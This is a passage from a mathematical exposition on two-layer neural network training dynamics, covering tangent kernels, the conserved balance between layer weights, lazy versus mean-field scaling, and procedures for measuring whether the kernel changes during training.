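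The average of the trained networks was close to the kernel prediction, and most individual networks lay within two standard deviations of it. The average differed from the prediction of the kernel for training only the last layer, so the surrogate updates to the earlier layers did change the function. The agreement was already good with 100 neurons per layer. The evidence covers one small regression problem under NTK scaling and doesn't show how the kernel changes in the mean-field regime.

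### Moments and behaviour at equal inputs

The next table compares the step kernels with the ReLU kernel for unit inputs and independent standard Gaussian $a$ and $w$. The surrogate is the Gaussian one above. With a surrogate, $|w|$ also appears inside $\tilde\sigma$, so no single average per direction is enough.

| Part of the kernel | Needed in each direction, besides the share of neurons | Value at 60° | Value at equal inputs | Near equal inputs |
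|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, output weights | average of $\lvert w\rvert^2$ | 0.305 | 0.5 | falls like $\varphi^2$ |
| ReLU, input weights | average of $a^2$ | 0.167 | 0.5 | kink, falls like $\varphi$ |
| Step, output weights | nothing | 0.333 | 0.5 | kink, falls like $\varphi$ |
| Step, input weights, ordinary gradient | nothing | 0 | 0 | zero everywhere |
| Step, input weights, delta function | average of $a^2/\lvert w\rvert^2$ | 0.092 | infinite | grows like $1/\varphi$ |
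| Step, input weights, surrogate | joint distribution of $a^2$ and $\lvert w\rvert$ | 0.071 | 0.225 | falls like $\varphi^2$ |

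## Deciding which moments to follow during training

For a ReLU network, the kernel at any instant depends only on the averages of $a^2$ and $|w|^2$ in each direction. These averages are much simpler than the full neuron distribution $\rho$, but in general they are not enough to follow training, because neurons that point the same way can turn at different speeds, and the averages do not determine those speeds. Tracking only the averages does work if every neuron starts with $|a|=|w|$.

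### What the output needs

The output depends on even less than the kernel does, only on the average of $a|w|$ in each direction of $w$. E and Wojtowytsch (2020), in *Representation formulas and pointwise properties for Barron functions*, describe a ReLU network this way, as a signed measure on the sphere of directions. They point out that this measure doesn't determine the gradient flow, because many neuron distributions share the same signed measure but train differently.

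The function does not determine the signed measure either. For example, neurons with input weights along the two coordinate axes can produce $x_1^2+x_2^2$ on the unit disk, and so can neurons with input weights spread evenly over all orientations. The kernels of these two networks generally differ.

### The motion of one neuron

As before, $x$ and $w$ include the extra coordinate if the network has biases. Write $w=|w|u$ and define

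$$g(u)=\mathbb E\big[r(x)\,\mathbf 1\{u\cdot x>0\}\,x\big].$$

This vector averages the inputs on which the neuron is active, weighted by their residuals. It depends on the neuron only through its direction. The mean-field velocities become $\dot a=|w|\,(u\cdot g)$ and $\dot w=a\,g$. Splitting $\dot w$ into a part along $u$ and a part perpendicular to it gives

$$\dot a=|w|\,(u\cdot g),\qquad \frac{d|w|}{dt}=a\,(u\cdot g),\qquad \dot u=\frac{a}{|w|}\,g_\perp,\qquad g_\perp=g-(u\cdot g)\,u.$$

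A neuron with positive $a$ turns towards $g$, and one with negative $a$ turns away from it. The speed is proportional to $|a|/|w|$, so neurons with small input weights and output weights of large magnitude turn fastest.

Multiply the first equation by $2a$ and the second by $2|w|$. Both right-hand sides equal $2a|w|\,(u\cdot g)$, so $a^2$ and $|w|^2$ always change by the same amount, and

$$\delta=a^2-|w|^2$$

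stays constant for each neuron throughout training. The data and the target do not matter, only the fact that the ReLU scales with its argument. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) proves the same law for every hidden neuron of a deep ReLU network, with the squared outgoing weights in place of $a^2$. A step neuron trained with the delta-function derivative keeps $|w|$ itself constant, since its output does not depend on $|w|$.

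With $m=a|w|$ for the neuron's contribution to the output, the two sizes follow from $m$ and $\delta$:

$$a^2=\tfrac12\big(\sqrt{\delta^2+4m^2}+\delta\big),\qquad |w|^2=\tfrac12\big(\sqrt{\delta^2+4m^2}-\delta\big).$$

If $\delta>0$, a neuron's output weight $a$ can never change sign, because $a^2\ge\delta$. If $\delta<0$, the sign can change, and the neuron then starts to turn in the opposite direction.

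Gradient flow conserves $\delta=a^2-|w|^2$ when both layers have the same learning rate. If the layers have learning rates $\eta_a$ and $\eta_w$, the conserved quantity is $\eta_w a^2-\eta_a|w|^2$, so a faster first layer has the same effect as larger output weights. One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes $\delta$ by $\eta^2(\dot a^2-|\dot w|^2)$. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ on both layers multiplies $\delta$ by $e^{-2\lambda t}$, which pushes neurons towards balance.

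Other optimisers conserve other quantities. *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) studies mirror flow, which applies the gradient to a transformed copy of the parameters. For one common transformation with a fixed constant $\lambda$, mirror flow conserves $\sqrt{a^2+\lambda}-\sum_i\sqrt{w_i^2+\lambda}$, where $w_i$ are the coordinates of $w$. If the weights grow without limit, $|a|$ approaches the sum of the absolute values $|w_i|$ instead of the length $|w|$.

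### Why three moments are not enough

The natural candidates to follow are the directional moments of $|w|^2$, $a|w|$ and $a^2$. Each changes because neurons already in a direction grow or shrink, at a rate proportional to $u\cdot g$, and because neurons turn into and out of that direction. A neuron that carries an amount $q$ of some quantity moves it across directions at the rate $(q\,a/|w|)\,g_\perp$. The equations of motion then give the following requirements.

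| Moment | Growth depends on | Turning depends on |
|---|---|---|
| $\lvert w\rvert^2$ | $2a\lvert w\rvert$ | $a\lvert w\rvert$ |
| $a\lvert w\rvert$ | $a^2+\lvert w\rvert^2$ | $a^2$ |
| $a^2$ | $2a\lvert w\rvert$ | $a^3/\lvert w\rvert$ |

Every entry except $a^3/|w|$ is one of the three moments. Adding $a^3/|w|$ to the list does not help, because its equation contains $a^4/|w|^2$, whose equation contains $a^5/|w|^3$, and so on without end.

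Symmetry can still reduce the number of variables to follow, as it did for the two Gaussian clouds. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian and the target depends only on $u_*\cdot x$ for a fixed unit vector $u_*$. If the initial distribution is symmetric around $u_*$, then $g(u)$ always lies in the plane of $u$ and $u_*$, and one need only follow the joint distribution of three numbers per neuron: $a$, $|w|$ and $u\cdot u_*$. Berthier and colleagues use this reduction with $|w|$ held at 1, which leaves the joint distribution of $a$ and $u\cdot u_*$.

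### One step with different balance

In this example, a network without biases takes two-dimensional inputs, and its neurons are all identical, with direction $u=(1,0)$ and $a|w|=1$. The training inputs are $x_1=(0.6,0.8)$ with target 2.6 and $x_2=(-0.1,1)$ with any target. The neurons are inactive on $x_2$ but would become active if they turned 5.7 degrees toward it. The output at $x_1$ is 0.6, so the residual there is 2, and averaging over the two examples gives $g=x_1$.

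The networks with $a=2$, $|w|=\frac12$ and $a=\frac12$, $|w|=2$ compute the same function, and their values of $a|w|$ grow at the same initial rate, $4.25\times0.6=2.55$. The table shows the result of one gradient step of length 0.1, with a balanced neuron for comparison.

| | $a=2$, $\lvert w\rvert=\frac12$ | $a=1$, $\lvert w\rvert=1$ | $a=\frac12$, $\lvert w\rvert=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\delta$ at the start | 3.75 | 0 | −3.75 |
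| $a/\lvert w\rvert$ at the start | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Angle turned | 14.5° | 4.3° | 1.1° |
| $a\lvert w\rvert$ after the step | 1.30 | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| $H_\rho(x_1,x_1)$ | 4.09 → 4.37 | 1.36 → 1.61 | 1.69 → 1.95 |
| $H_\rho(x_1,x_2)$ | 0 → 3.10 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| $H_\rho(x_2,x_2)$ | 0 → 4.17 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

In the first network, the neurons have turned far enough to become active on $x_2$, so training can now change the output there. In the third network, the kernel has grown by about 15 percent at $x_1$ and is still zero at $x_2$. Because the step has finite length, it also changes $\delta$ slightly, from 3.75 to 3.71 in the first network.

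These networks had different kernels from the start, so they do not show whether the three moments are enough to follow. A network with equal numbers of the first and third kinds of neuron has an average of 2.125 for both $a^2$ and $|w|^2$, and an average of 1 for $a|w|$. A network of balanced neurons with $|w|^2=2.125$, of which 73.5 percent have positive $a$ and the rest negative, has the same three averages, with all its weights in the same single direction. The two networks therefore start with the same output and the same kernel at every input. After the same step, $H_\rho(x_2,x_2)$ is 2.09 in the mixed network and still 0 in the balanced one, so the three moments do not determine how the kernel changes.

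### The balanced case

If $|a|=|w|$ at the start, then $\delta=0$ and the equality stays true throughout training. The ratio $a/|w|$ is $1$ or $-1$, so all neurons with the same direction and the same sign of $a$ turn together, whatever their sizes. The troublesome moment $a^3/|w|$ then reduces to $a|w|$.

Let $\nu_+$ be the measure that assigns to each set of directions the average of $|w|^2$ over the neurons with positive $a$ that point there, counting all other neurons as zero. Define $\nu_-$ in the same way for negative $a$. These two measures give both the output and the kernel:

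$$f(x)=\int\sigma(u\cdot x)\,(\nu_+-\nu_-)(du),$$

$$H_\rho(x,x')=\int\big[\sigma(u\cdot x)\sigma(u\cdot x')+x\cdot x'\,\mathbf 1\{u\cdot x>0,\,u\cdot x'>0\}\big](\nu_++\nu_-)(du).$$

They also determine their own future, because $g$ depends only on the residual:

$$\partial_t\nu_\pm=\pm\big[\,2(u\cdot g)\,\nu_\pm-\nabla_u\cdot(\nu_\pm\,g_\perp)\,\big].$$

Here $\nabla_u\cdot$ is the divergence on the sphere. The first term is growth, which changes the total mass of $\nu_\pm$, and the second is rotation. The flow of $\rho$, by contrast, only moves mass around. Adding the same measure to $\nu_+$ and $\nu_-$ leaves the function unchanged but enlarges the kernel, so the difference $\nu_+ - \nu_-$ alone is still not enough to determine how the function changes during training.

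Chizat, Colombo and colleagues (2026) use this reduction in *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies* to study how fast such networks converge. They also set $\nu_-=0$, which restricts the network to sufficiently smooth functions that take equal values at $x$ and $-x$, up to an added constant. Their growth term has a factor of 4, which is correct if $(a,w)$ is jointly scaled to length 1. The equation above has a factor of 2 because it uses plain gradient flow with $|w|=1$.

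Balanced neurons that start small turn long before they grow large, because their turning speed does not depend on their size, while their growth rate is proportional to it. If $u\cdot g=1$, a balanced neuron of size 0.001 needs about 6.9 units of time to reach size 1, but it can turn most of the way towards its final direction within one unit. *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2022) proves that when balanced networks are trained on orthogonal inputs, the neurons first gather around a few directions while still close to zero, and start to fit the data only after a time proportional to the logarithm of one over the initial size.

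A neuron that starts near zero ends up nearly balanced, but only after its weights have grown. As *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (2020) explains, $\delta$ starts tiny and stays tiny during this growth. A neuron with $a=0.01$ and $|w|=0.001$ starts with $a/|w|=10$, and the ratio is within 0.01 percent of 1 by the time $a|w|$ reaches 1. Most of the change in the direction of $w$ happens in between, so a small initialization alone does not justify the balanced equations.

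Standard initialisation draws the two layers independently, and *On the symmetries in the dynamics of wide two-layer neural networks* (2022) does the same in its mean-field analysis to stay close to practice. If $a$ is standard Gaussian and each input weight has variance $1/D$, then for large $D$, $|w|\approx1$ and $\delta$ has mean zero and variance about 2. Among neurons pointing in any given direction, half turn one way and half the other, and about a third turn faster than a balanced neuron would. If each input weight instead has variance 1 and there are 100 inputs, then $|w|\approx10$ and typical neurons turn ten times more slowly than they do with variance $1/D$.

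### Unbalanced initialisation

Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solved the motion exactly for a single linear neuron, $f(x)=a\,w\cdot x$, with a linear target $\beta_*\cdot x$ and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. The state is $m=a|w|$ and the cosine $c$ of the angle between $w$ and $\beta_*$:

$$\dot m=\sqrt{\delta^2+4m^2}\,\big(c\,|\beta_*|-m\big),\qquad \dot c=\frac{a}{|w|}\,|\beta_*|\,(1-c^2).$$

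They call a neuron with $\delta>0$ upstream, because the earlier layer learns faster, and one with $\delta<0$ downstream.

A strongly upstream neuron aligns first and then fits the target exponentially fast, while a strongly downstream neuron fits as well as it can in its current direction and turns later. For a downstream neuron with $|\beta_*|=1$ and $\delta=-100$, the first fit takes about 0.01 units of time, and turning from $c=0.1$ to $c=0.9$ takes about 300. The tangent kernel of the upstream neuron hardly changes, even though $w$ turns completely, because the $a^2$ term dominates the kernel and $a$ barely moves. Strong upstream imbalance therefore gives lazy training for this linear neuron.

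ReLU networks behave differently because turning a neuron changes which inputs activate it. The size and direction equations above still hold for every neuron, and Kunin and colleagues give them in an equivalent form that also covers leaky ReLUs. With $\delta\gg0$ and small $a|w|$, the turning factor is about $\delta/(a|w|)$, so neurons turn faster when the initial output is smaller. The kernel then changes a great deal while the parameters move only a short distance. With $\delta\ll0$, the directions stay almost fixed and the network reweights its initial features. If it has too few neurons to fit the data that way, the neurons eventually start to turn.

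The experiments used wide ReLU networks trained on data from a narrow "teacher" ReLU network. The initial input weights had length $\tau/\kappa$ and the output weights were $\pm\kappa\tau$, so the product $|a||w|=\tau^2$ was independent of $\kappa$, while the turning factor was $\pm\kappa^2$. A large $\tau$ gave lazy training. At small $\tau$ in two dimensions, upstream neurons lined up closely with the teacher's neurons, but downstream neurons did not. In 100 dimensions, small $\tau$ with large positive $\delta$ gave the lowest test loss.

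Kunin and colleagues also found effects in deeper networks, where their equations no longer apply. For example, shrinking the initial embedding weights of a one-layer transformer, which make up less than 6 percent of its parameters, made it generalise much sooner on modular arithmetic.

Mean-field and NTK scaling give the same initial distribution of $\delta$, so balance does not distinguish the two regimes. Kunin and colleagues left open how the spread of $\delta$ across neurons affects feature learning in finite networks.

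*Learning Reshapes Power-Law Anisotropy in Internal Representations* (Nakamuta and Teramae, 2026) solves a case with such a spread. The network is linear and infinitely wide, has as many outputs as inputs, and starts with independent Gaussian weights of standard deviation $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_w$ in the two layers. The target splits into components of different strengths $\theta$, and the network learns each one independently. How a component changes the layers depends on the ratio $\theta/[\alpha(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_w^2)]$, where $\alpha$ is the output scale. If $\sigma_a$ is much larger than $\sigma_w$, components with a ratio between about $\sigma_w/\sigma_a$ and 1 change mainly the first layer. Stronger components change both layers, and weaker ones leave the hidden layer's response almost unchanged.

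Their solution also shows that balance shifts the boundary of the lazy regime. The hidden layer's response stays close to its initial form if

$$\alpha\gg\frac{\theta_0}{\sigma_w\sqrt{2\sigma_w^2+\sigma_a^2}},$$

where $\theta_0$ is the strength of the strongest component. For $\theta_0=1$, the right-hand side is 0.58 if $\sigma_a=\sigma_w=1$ and 1.0 if $\sigma_a=10$ and $\sigma_w=0.1$. It falls to 0.007 if $\sigma_a=0.1$ and $\sigma_w=10$, so a network with large input weights can be lazy at an output scale far below one.

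## Setting the output scale and testing whether the kernel moves

Whether training changes the kernel $H_\rho$ depends mainly on the factor in front of the sum over neurons. Counting powers of the width $N$ shows how this change scales as $N$ grows, but for a particular network one has to measure the kernel.

### Counting powers of the width

Divide the sum by $N^\gamma$, so that $f(x)=N^{-\gamma}\sum_i a_i\sigma(w_i\cdot x+b_i)$, and train with learning rate $\eta$. The output then changes at a rate set by $\eta N^{1-2\gamma}H_\rho$. The choice $\eta=N^{2\gamma-1}$ keeps this kernel of order one, so the error shrinks equally fast for every $\gamma$. With $h$ for one neuron's contribution, as before, the velocity of a neuron is

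$$\eta\,N^{-\gamma}\,\mathbb E[r\,\nabla_\theta h]=N^{\gamma-1}\,\mathbb E[r\,\nabla_\theta h].$$

For $N=10{,}000$ the orders of magnitude are as follows.

| $\gamma$ | Learning rate | Distance each neuron moves | Typical initial output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (NTK) | 1 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| 3/4 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.071 |
| 1 (mean-field) | 10,000 | 1 | 0.0071 |

The last column assumes a ReLU network without biases, standard Gaussian weights and an input of length 1, so each neuron's contribution has variance $\frac12$.

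Weight changes of 0.01 are enough to fit a target of order one because they all push the output in the same direction, for a total change of $10{,}000\times0.01/\sqrt{10{,}000}=1$. Golikov (2020), in *Towards a General Theory of Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Classifiers*, makes this precise by splitting each weight into its initial value and a change. Changes in one layer, multiplied by initial values in the other, contribute an amount of order one for every $\gamma$. Products of changes in both layers contribute at most $N^{\gamma-1}$. This bound is of order one under mean-field scaling but only 0.01 under NTK scaling, so an NTK-scaled network is nearly linear in the weight changes.

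### The output scale and the kernel limit

In the notation $f=\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i a_i\sigma(w_i\cdot x+b_i)$, the exponent $\gamma$ corresponds to $\alpha=N^{1-\gamma}$, which is $\sqrt N$ for NTK scaling and 1 for mean-field scaling. Each neuron moves a distance of order $1/\alpha$.

Mei and colleagues choose units of time in which the error shrinks at a rate independent of $\alpha$. The residual equation then keeps the form it had without $\alpha$, and the continuity equation gains a factor $1/\alpha$:

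$$\partial_t\rho_t=-\frac1\alpha\nabla\cdot\big(\rho_t\,\mathbb E[r_t\nabla_\theta h]\big).$$

If $\alpha$ is large, $\rho_t$ hardly moves, which suggests replacing $H_{\rho_t}$ in the residual equation by the initial kernel $H_{\rho_0}$. Call the solution of this linearised equation $r^*_t$. Their theorem bounds the gap by

$$\|r_t-r_t^*\|\le C\,\frac{D^{3/2}\,t^2}{\alpha}.$$

Here $D$ counts all the parameters of one neuron, including $a$, so it is one larger than the $D$ in the kernel formulas. The constant $C$ depends on the activation, the data and the initial loss. If the output weights are also trained, the bound has an extra factor that stays bounded as long as $t$ is not much larger than $\alpha$.

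The factor of $t^2$ appears because the error in the residual accumulates changes in the kernel. By time $s$ the neurons have moved a distance of order $s/\alpha$, and the kernel has changed by a similar amount. Integrating $s/\alpha$ from 0 to $t$ gives $t^2/(2\alpha)$. Training twice as long with the same guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be four times as large, which under NTK scaling means sixteen times as many neurons.

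The bound can be loose. The formula for the kernel's rate of change contains only odd powers of $a$, so the rate averages to zero at initialization if the output weights are symmetric about zero for each $w$. The kernel then changes by order $1/\alpha^2$, or $1/N$ under NTK scaling, although each neuron still moves by order $1/\alpha$.

The theorem requires a bounded, differentiable activation and initial output weights within a fixed range. The ReLU is unbounded, the step function is not differentiable, and Gaussian output weights have no fixed range, so the theorem covers none of the standard networks in the earlier sections. *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar result for ReLU networks on a finite dataset, using a different method. With initial weights of order one, the input weights move by at most a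 constant times $(\log N)/\alpha$ throughout training. The proof assumes that both parts of the initial kernel matrix are invertible.

### Why lazy behaviour comes first

A component of the residual that belongs to an eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the initial kernel shrinks like $e^{-\lambda t}$, while neurons need a time of order $\alpha$ to move a distance of order one. If $\alpha=100$, a component with $\lambda=1$ decays to almost nothing well before $t=100$, so the network learns it with its initial kernel. At $t=100$, a component with $\lambda=0.001$ has lost only about 10 percent of its size. If such components make up a large part of the target, the neurons continue to move, and the network learns the rest with a kernel that has changed. The same network can therefore be lazy early in training and mean-field later.

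The late stage need not occur. Neurons move only while there is a residual, so if the kernel's smallest eigenvalue on the training set is $\lambda_{\min}$, the total distance they move is at most of order $1/(\alpha\lambda_{\min})$. For smooth models with squared loss and zero initial output, Chizat and colleagues prove that training stays close to the linearised model for all time if $\alpha$ exceeds a threshold proportional to $\lambda_{\min}^{-3/2}$. This guarantee does not apply if the loss is an average over a smooth distribution of inputs, because the eigenvalues then have no positive minimum.

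### The lazy criterion

The theorems above have constants that are hard to evaluate. Chizat and colleagues also give a quantity that one can compute before training. Compare two effects of one small gradient step. The loss falls by a relative amount proportional to $\|\nabla L\|^2/L$. The gradient of the output, which determines the kernel, changes by a relative amount of at most $\|\nabla L\|\,\|\nabla^2 f\|/\|\nabla f\|$. Training is lazy if the loss falls much faster than the gradient changes, and for squared loss this holds if

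$$\kappa=\|y-f_0\|\,\frac{\|\nabla^2_\theta f\|}{\|\nabla_\theta f\|^2}\ll1.$$

A model is lazy if it starts close to the target, has little curvature in its parameters, or has a large gradient. Multiplying $f$ by $\alpha$ multiplies the curvature by $\alpha$ and the squared gradient by $\alpha^2$, so $\kappa$ falls like $1/\alpha$ as long as the initial output stays bounded. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach show that for two-layer networks with smooth, independent, mean-zero neurons, the average of $\kappa$ is at most of order $1/\sqrt N+1/\alpha$. The $1/\sqrt N$ term comes from the random initial output, and mirrored initialization removes it. With $N=10{,}000$, the sum is 0.02 under NTK scaling and about 1 under mean-field scaling.

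Training can be solved exactly for a ReLU network without biases and a single training example, $x=1$ with target 1. Half the neurons start at $(a,w)=(1,1)$ and half at $(-1,1)$, so the output starts at zero. Training multiplies both weights of every neuron in the first half by a factor $e^s$ and divides both weights in the other half by the same factor. The output at $x=1$ is then $\alpha\sinh 2s$ and the kernel is $2\cosh 2s$. At the end of training $\sinh 2s=1/\alpha$, so the kernel has grown by a factor of $\sqrt{1+1/\alpha^2}$. The criterion gives $\kappa=1/(2\alpha)$.

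| $\alpha$ | $\kappa$ | Relative movement of $w$ | Growth of the kernel | Time to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 252% | × 10.05 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 47% | × 1.41 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 5.0% | × 1.005 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.5% | × 1.00005 | 0.35 |

With a fixed kernel, the error halves in 0.35 units of time. For $\alpha\ge10$, $\kappa$ almost equals the relative movement of the weights, and the relative change of the kernel is about $2\kappa^2$.

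The condition $\kappa\ll1$ is sufficient but not necessary for the trained function to match that of the linearised model. At $\alpha=0.1$ the kernel grows tenfold, but the two functions are still exactly the same. At every $\alpha$, both equal $x$ for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones.

### The two scalings among all the others

The factor in front of the sum, the initial sizes of the weights and the learning rates can all depend on $N$. Most combinations are useless because the output diverges or never changes. Golikov found limits that avoid both problems for every $\gamma$ from $\frac12$ to 1. Strictly between these values, the initial output vanishes as in the mean-field case, and the neurons stay fixed as under NTK scaling. All these intermediate scalings behave alike in the limit, which is consistent with the finding in *Dynamically Stable Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Classifiers*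 (Golikov, 2020) that uncountably many stable scalings lead to only finitely many distinct limits.

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, classified scalings for networks of any depth. A scaling assigns each layer one exponent for a fixed multiplier and one for its initial variance, and assigns another to the learning rate. They proved that under every stable scaling whose output changes during training, either the last hidden layer's response to inputs changes by an amount of order one, or the output follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both. In the first case, called feature learning, the initial output must be zero in the limit. With one hidden layer, their scaling with the largest possible updates is the mean-field one up to a symmetry. PyTorch's default scaling needs a learning rate that shrinks like $1/N$ to avoid blowing up, and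 it then gives a fixed kernel. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the dichotomy to adaptive optimisers, for which the fixed kernel becomes a nonlinear operator.

The proof of the dichotomy requires an activation with a well-behaved second derivative, which the ReLU lacks, and a training time that doesn't grow with $N$. The dichotomy also doesn't classify a single network, because the same network can belong to families with different limits. For example, a network with 10,000 neurons and $\alpha=100$ belongs both to the family $\alpha=\sqrt N$, which becomes lazy as $N$ grows, and to the family with constant $\alpha=100$, which has a feature-learning limit.

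For ReLU networks, the phase diagram of Luo and colleagues shows more detail. Let $s_N$ be the factor in front of the sum, and let $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_w$ be the initial standard deviations of the output and input weights. After rescaling time, only two exponents matter for large $N$:

$$\gamma=-\frac{\log(s_N\sigma_a\sigma_w)}{\log N},\qquad \gamma'=-\frac{\log(\sigma_a/\sigma_w)}{\log N}.$$

If the initial weights are of order one, this $\gamma$ is the exponent used above. Luo and colleagues measure how far the input weights move relative to their initial size. In the linear regime, where $\gamma<1$ or $\gamma'>\gamma-1$, this ratio tends to zero as $N$ grows. In the condensed regime, where $\gamma>1$ and $\gamma'<\gamma-1$, it tends to infinity, and the neurons that contribute most gather in a few directions. On the boundary between the regimes, the ratio stays of order one. Mean-field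 scaling, at $\gamma=1$ and $\gamma'=0$, is the corner of this boundary.

The boundary is at $\gamma=1$ because a network whose neurons stay near their initial values can produce outputs of size about $Ns_N\sigma_a\sigma_w=N^{1-\gamma}$. This is large enough to fit the data when $\gamma<1$, but when $\gamma>1$ the weights have to grow first. Even then, the network remains lazy if its output weights start much smaller than its input weights, because the output weights can grow a great deal before the input weights change much, and the output is linear in the output weights. The proof for the condensed regime assumes that training reaches a small loss.

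The LeCun and He initialisations have $\gamma=\gamma'=\frac12$ and are well inside the linear regime. Xavier initialisation, which makes the weights in both layers equally small when $N\gg d$, has $\gamma=1$ and $\gamma'=0$. A very wide two-layer ReLU network with Xavier initialisation therefore follows mean-field dynamics under plain gradient flow, without an explicit factor of $1/N$.

### Noise moves the neurons but not the distribution

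Chen, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Mean-Field Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, showed that at large $\alpha$ the lazy regime survives noisy gradient descent with weight decay, even though every neuron eventually moves far from its starting point. They match the weight decay to the Gaussian initialisation, so that without data the noise would move the neurons but leave their distribution unchanged. When the network is trained on data at large $\alpha$, the distribution still changes little, so the kernel, which depends only on the distribution, stays nearly constant.

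Training then minimises the squared loss plus $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\rho_0$. A large $\alpha$ keeps this divergence small because a slight reweighting of the neurons is enough to fit the target. Multiplying the initial density by $1+g(\theta)/\alpha$, where $g$ has mean zero, changes the output by $\int h\,g\,d\rho_0$, which is of order one, while the divergence is only about $\frac1{2\alpha^2}\int g^2d\rho_0$.

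This result holds for all times, whereas Mei and colleagues' bound grows with $t$. The loss falls exponentially, but only down to a certain accuracy. The analysis covers the infinitely wide network in continuous time.

### Testing a network

Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, describe a wide network's regime as depending jointly on its initialisation scale, learning rate and width. The following procedure, for a network whose regime is unknown, combines the measurements of Chizat and colleagues with those of Luo and colleagues.

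1. Subtract the initial output from the network, or use mirrored initialization, so that training starts at zero output for every $\alpha$.
2. Train $\alpha f$ on the loss divided by $\alpha^2$, for $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1,000 in factors of ten, with the same initial parameters each time. Dividing by $\alpha^2$ keeps the initial speed of the error the same.
3. Stop all runs at the same training loss. Compute the kernel matrix $\mathbf K_t$ on a fixed set of inputs and record $\|\mathbf K_t-\mathbf K_0\|/\|\mathbf K_0\|$, along with the relative movement of the input weights.
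4. Train the linearised model $f_0+\nabla_\theta f\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$ from the same start, and compare its outputs with the network's at inputs outside the training set.
5. Repeat at several widths and plot the logarithm of each change against $\log N$. A negative slope means that the network becomes lazy as it widens, and a slope near zero indicates mean-field behaviour.

Luo and colleagues fitted such slopes for the movement of the input weights in networks of 1,000 to 40,000 neurons trained on four data points. The slopes changed sign close to the predicted boundary, and a similar experiment on MNIST gave similar results.

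Each measurement can mislead. The relative kernel change mostly reflects the largest eigenvalues, while the slowest errors depend on the smallest. For example, suppose training changes the kernel matrix as follows:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.99\\0.99&1\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}1.01&0.98\\0.98&1.01\end{pmatrix}.$$

The relative change is 1 percent, but the smaller eigenvalue rises from 0.01 to 0.03, so the difference between the two errors shrinks three times as fast. A large relative change can also mislead. In the exactly solved network with $\alpha=0.1$, the kernel grows tenfold without changing its shape, and the only effect is faster training. Recording the smallest eigenvalues helps, as does comparing the two matrices again after scaling them to the same norm.

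The distance the weights move is not a reliable measure of how much the kernel changes. Noise moves the weights a long way without changing the kernel. A network with very small initial output weights can change them by many times their initial size and still be lazy, which is why Luo and colleagues track only the input weights. Conversely, the kernel can change a great deal while the parameters as a whole move only a short distance, as with the ReLU neurons in the previous section that have large output weights and tiny input weights.

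The exactly solved network shows that a network can agree with its linearised model at the end of training even though its kernel has changed, so the two should be compared throughout training. Disagreement isn't conclusive either, because a large step size can make the two models differ even when they would agree under gradient flow.

A poor result at large $\alpha$ may mean that training stopped too early. Chizat and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from 1 to $10^7$ on VGG-11, a convolutional network for images. As $\alpha$ grew, test accuracy fell and then levelled off, as expected on the way to the lazy regime. But training accuracy was also low, because the linearised model had very unequal eigenvalues and was slow to train.

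The boundary is also not at $\alpha=1$ for every network, because it depends on the scale of the initial weights. Doubling all the initial weights of a ReLU network has the same effect on laziness as multiplying $\alpha$ by 4.

Chizat and colleagues also measured the share of ReLU neurons that are active on the same inputs before and after training. In a large network, a value near 100 percent is strong evidence of laziness but not proof, because the share is 100 percent at every $\alpha$ in the solved example. The spectrum of the hidden layer provides another check. In the linear network that Nakamuta and Teramae solved, the variances of the inputs fall off as a power of their rank. The eigenvalues of the hidden layer's response fall off with the same power in the lazy regime, but in the feature-learning regime they first fall off more steeply and then partly recover.

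### The dispute over features in the lazy regime

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, object to the usual claim that lazy networks learn no features. They accept that each hidden neuron's response barely changes, but argue that the change across the whole layer does not vanish. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers to predict words from neighbouring words. The change in the last hidden layer had an average length of 4.9 with 10,000 neurons per layer and 10.6 with 30,000. They also offer a proof that the inner product between the hidden responses to two inputs changes during training, even in the infinite-width limit.

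Power counting explains much of this. If each of $N=10{,}000$ neurons changes its response by $1/\sqrt{N}=0.01$, the change of the layer has length $\sqrt{10{,}000\times0.01^2}=1$, and this length is the same at any width. The response itself has length $\sqrt{N/2}\approx71$ for standard Gaussian weights and an input of length 1, so the relative change is 1.4 percent and shrinks as $N$ grows. The relative change of the inner products also shrinks, because they are sums of order $N$ and change by an amount of order one. The proof writes the initial inner product as an average per neuron but the changes as sums over neurons, which makes the two look comparable in size.

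The experiment does not fit the lazy theory, but it doesn't fit the argument well either. In the lazy limit, as the layers widen, the length of the change should stay constant and the largest change of any single neuron should shrink. Here the length more than doubled, and the largest single-neuron change rose from 0.096 to 0.138. Two widths are too few to establish a trend.

St-Arnaud and colleagues are right that many tiny changes add up to a large effect on the output. The tangent kernel already includes this effect in the part that comes from training the input weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the standard view that the tangent kernel can be richer than the kernel of random features, but its features are still fixed. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise states that hidden representations stay close to their initial values. On this account,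 when lazy networks predict well, it shows that their initial features suit the task, not that training improved those features.

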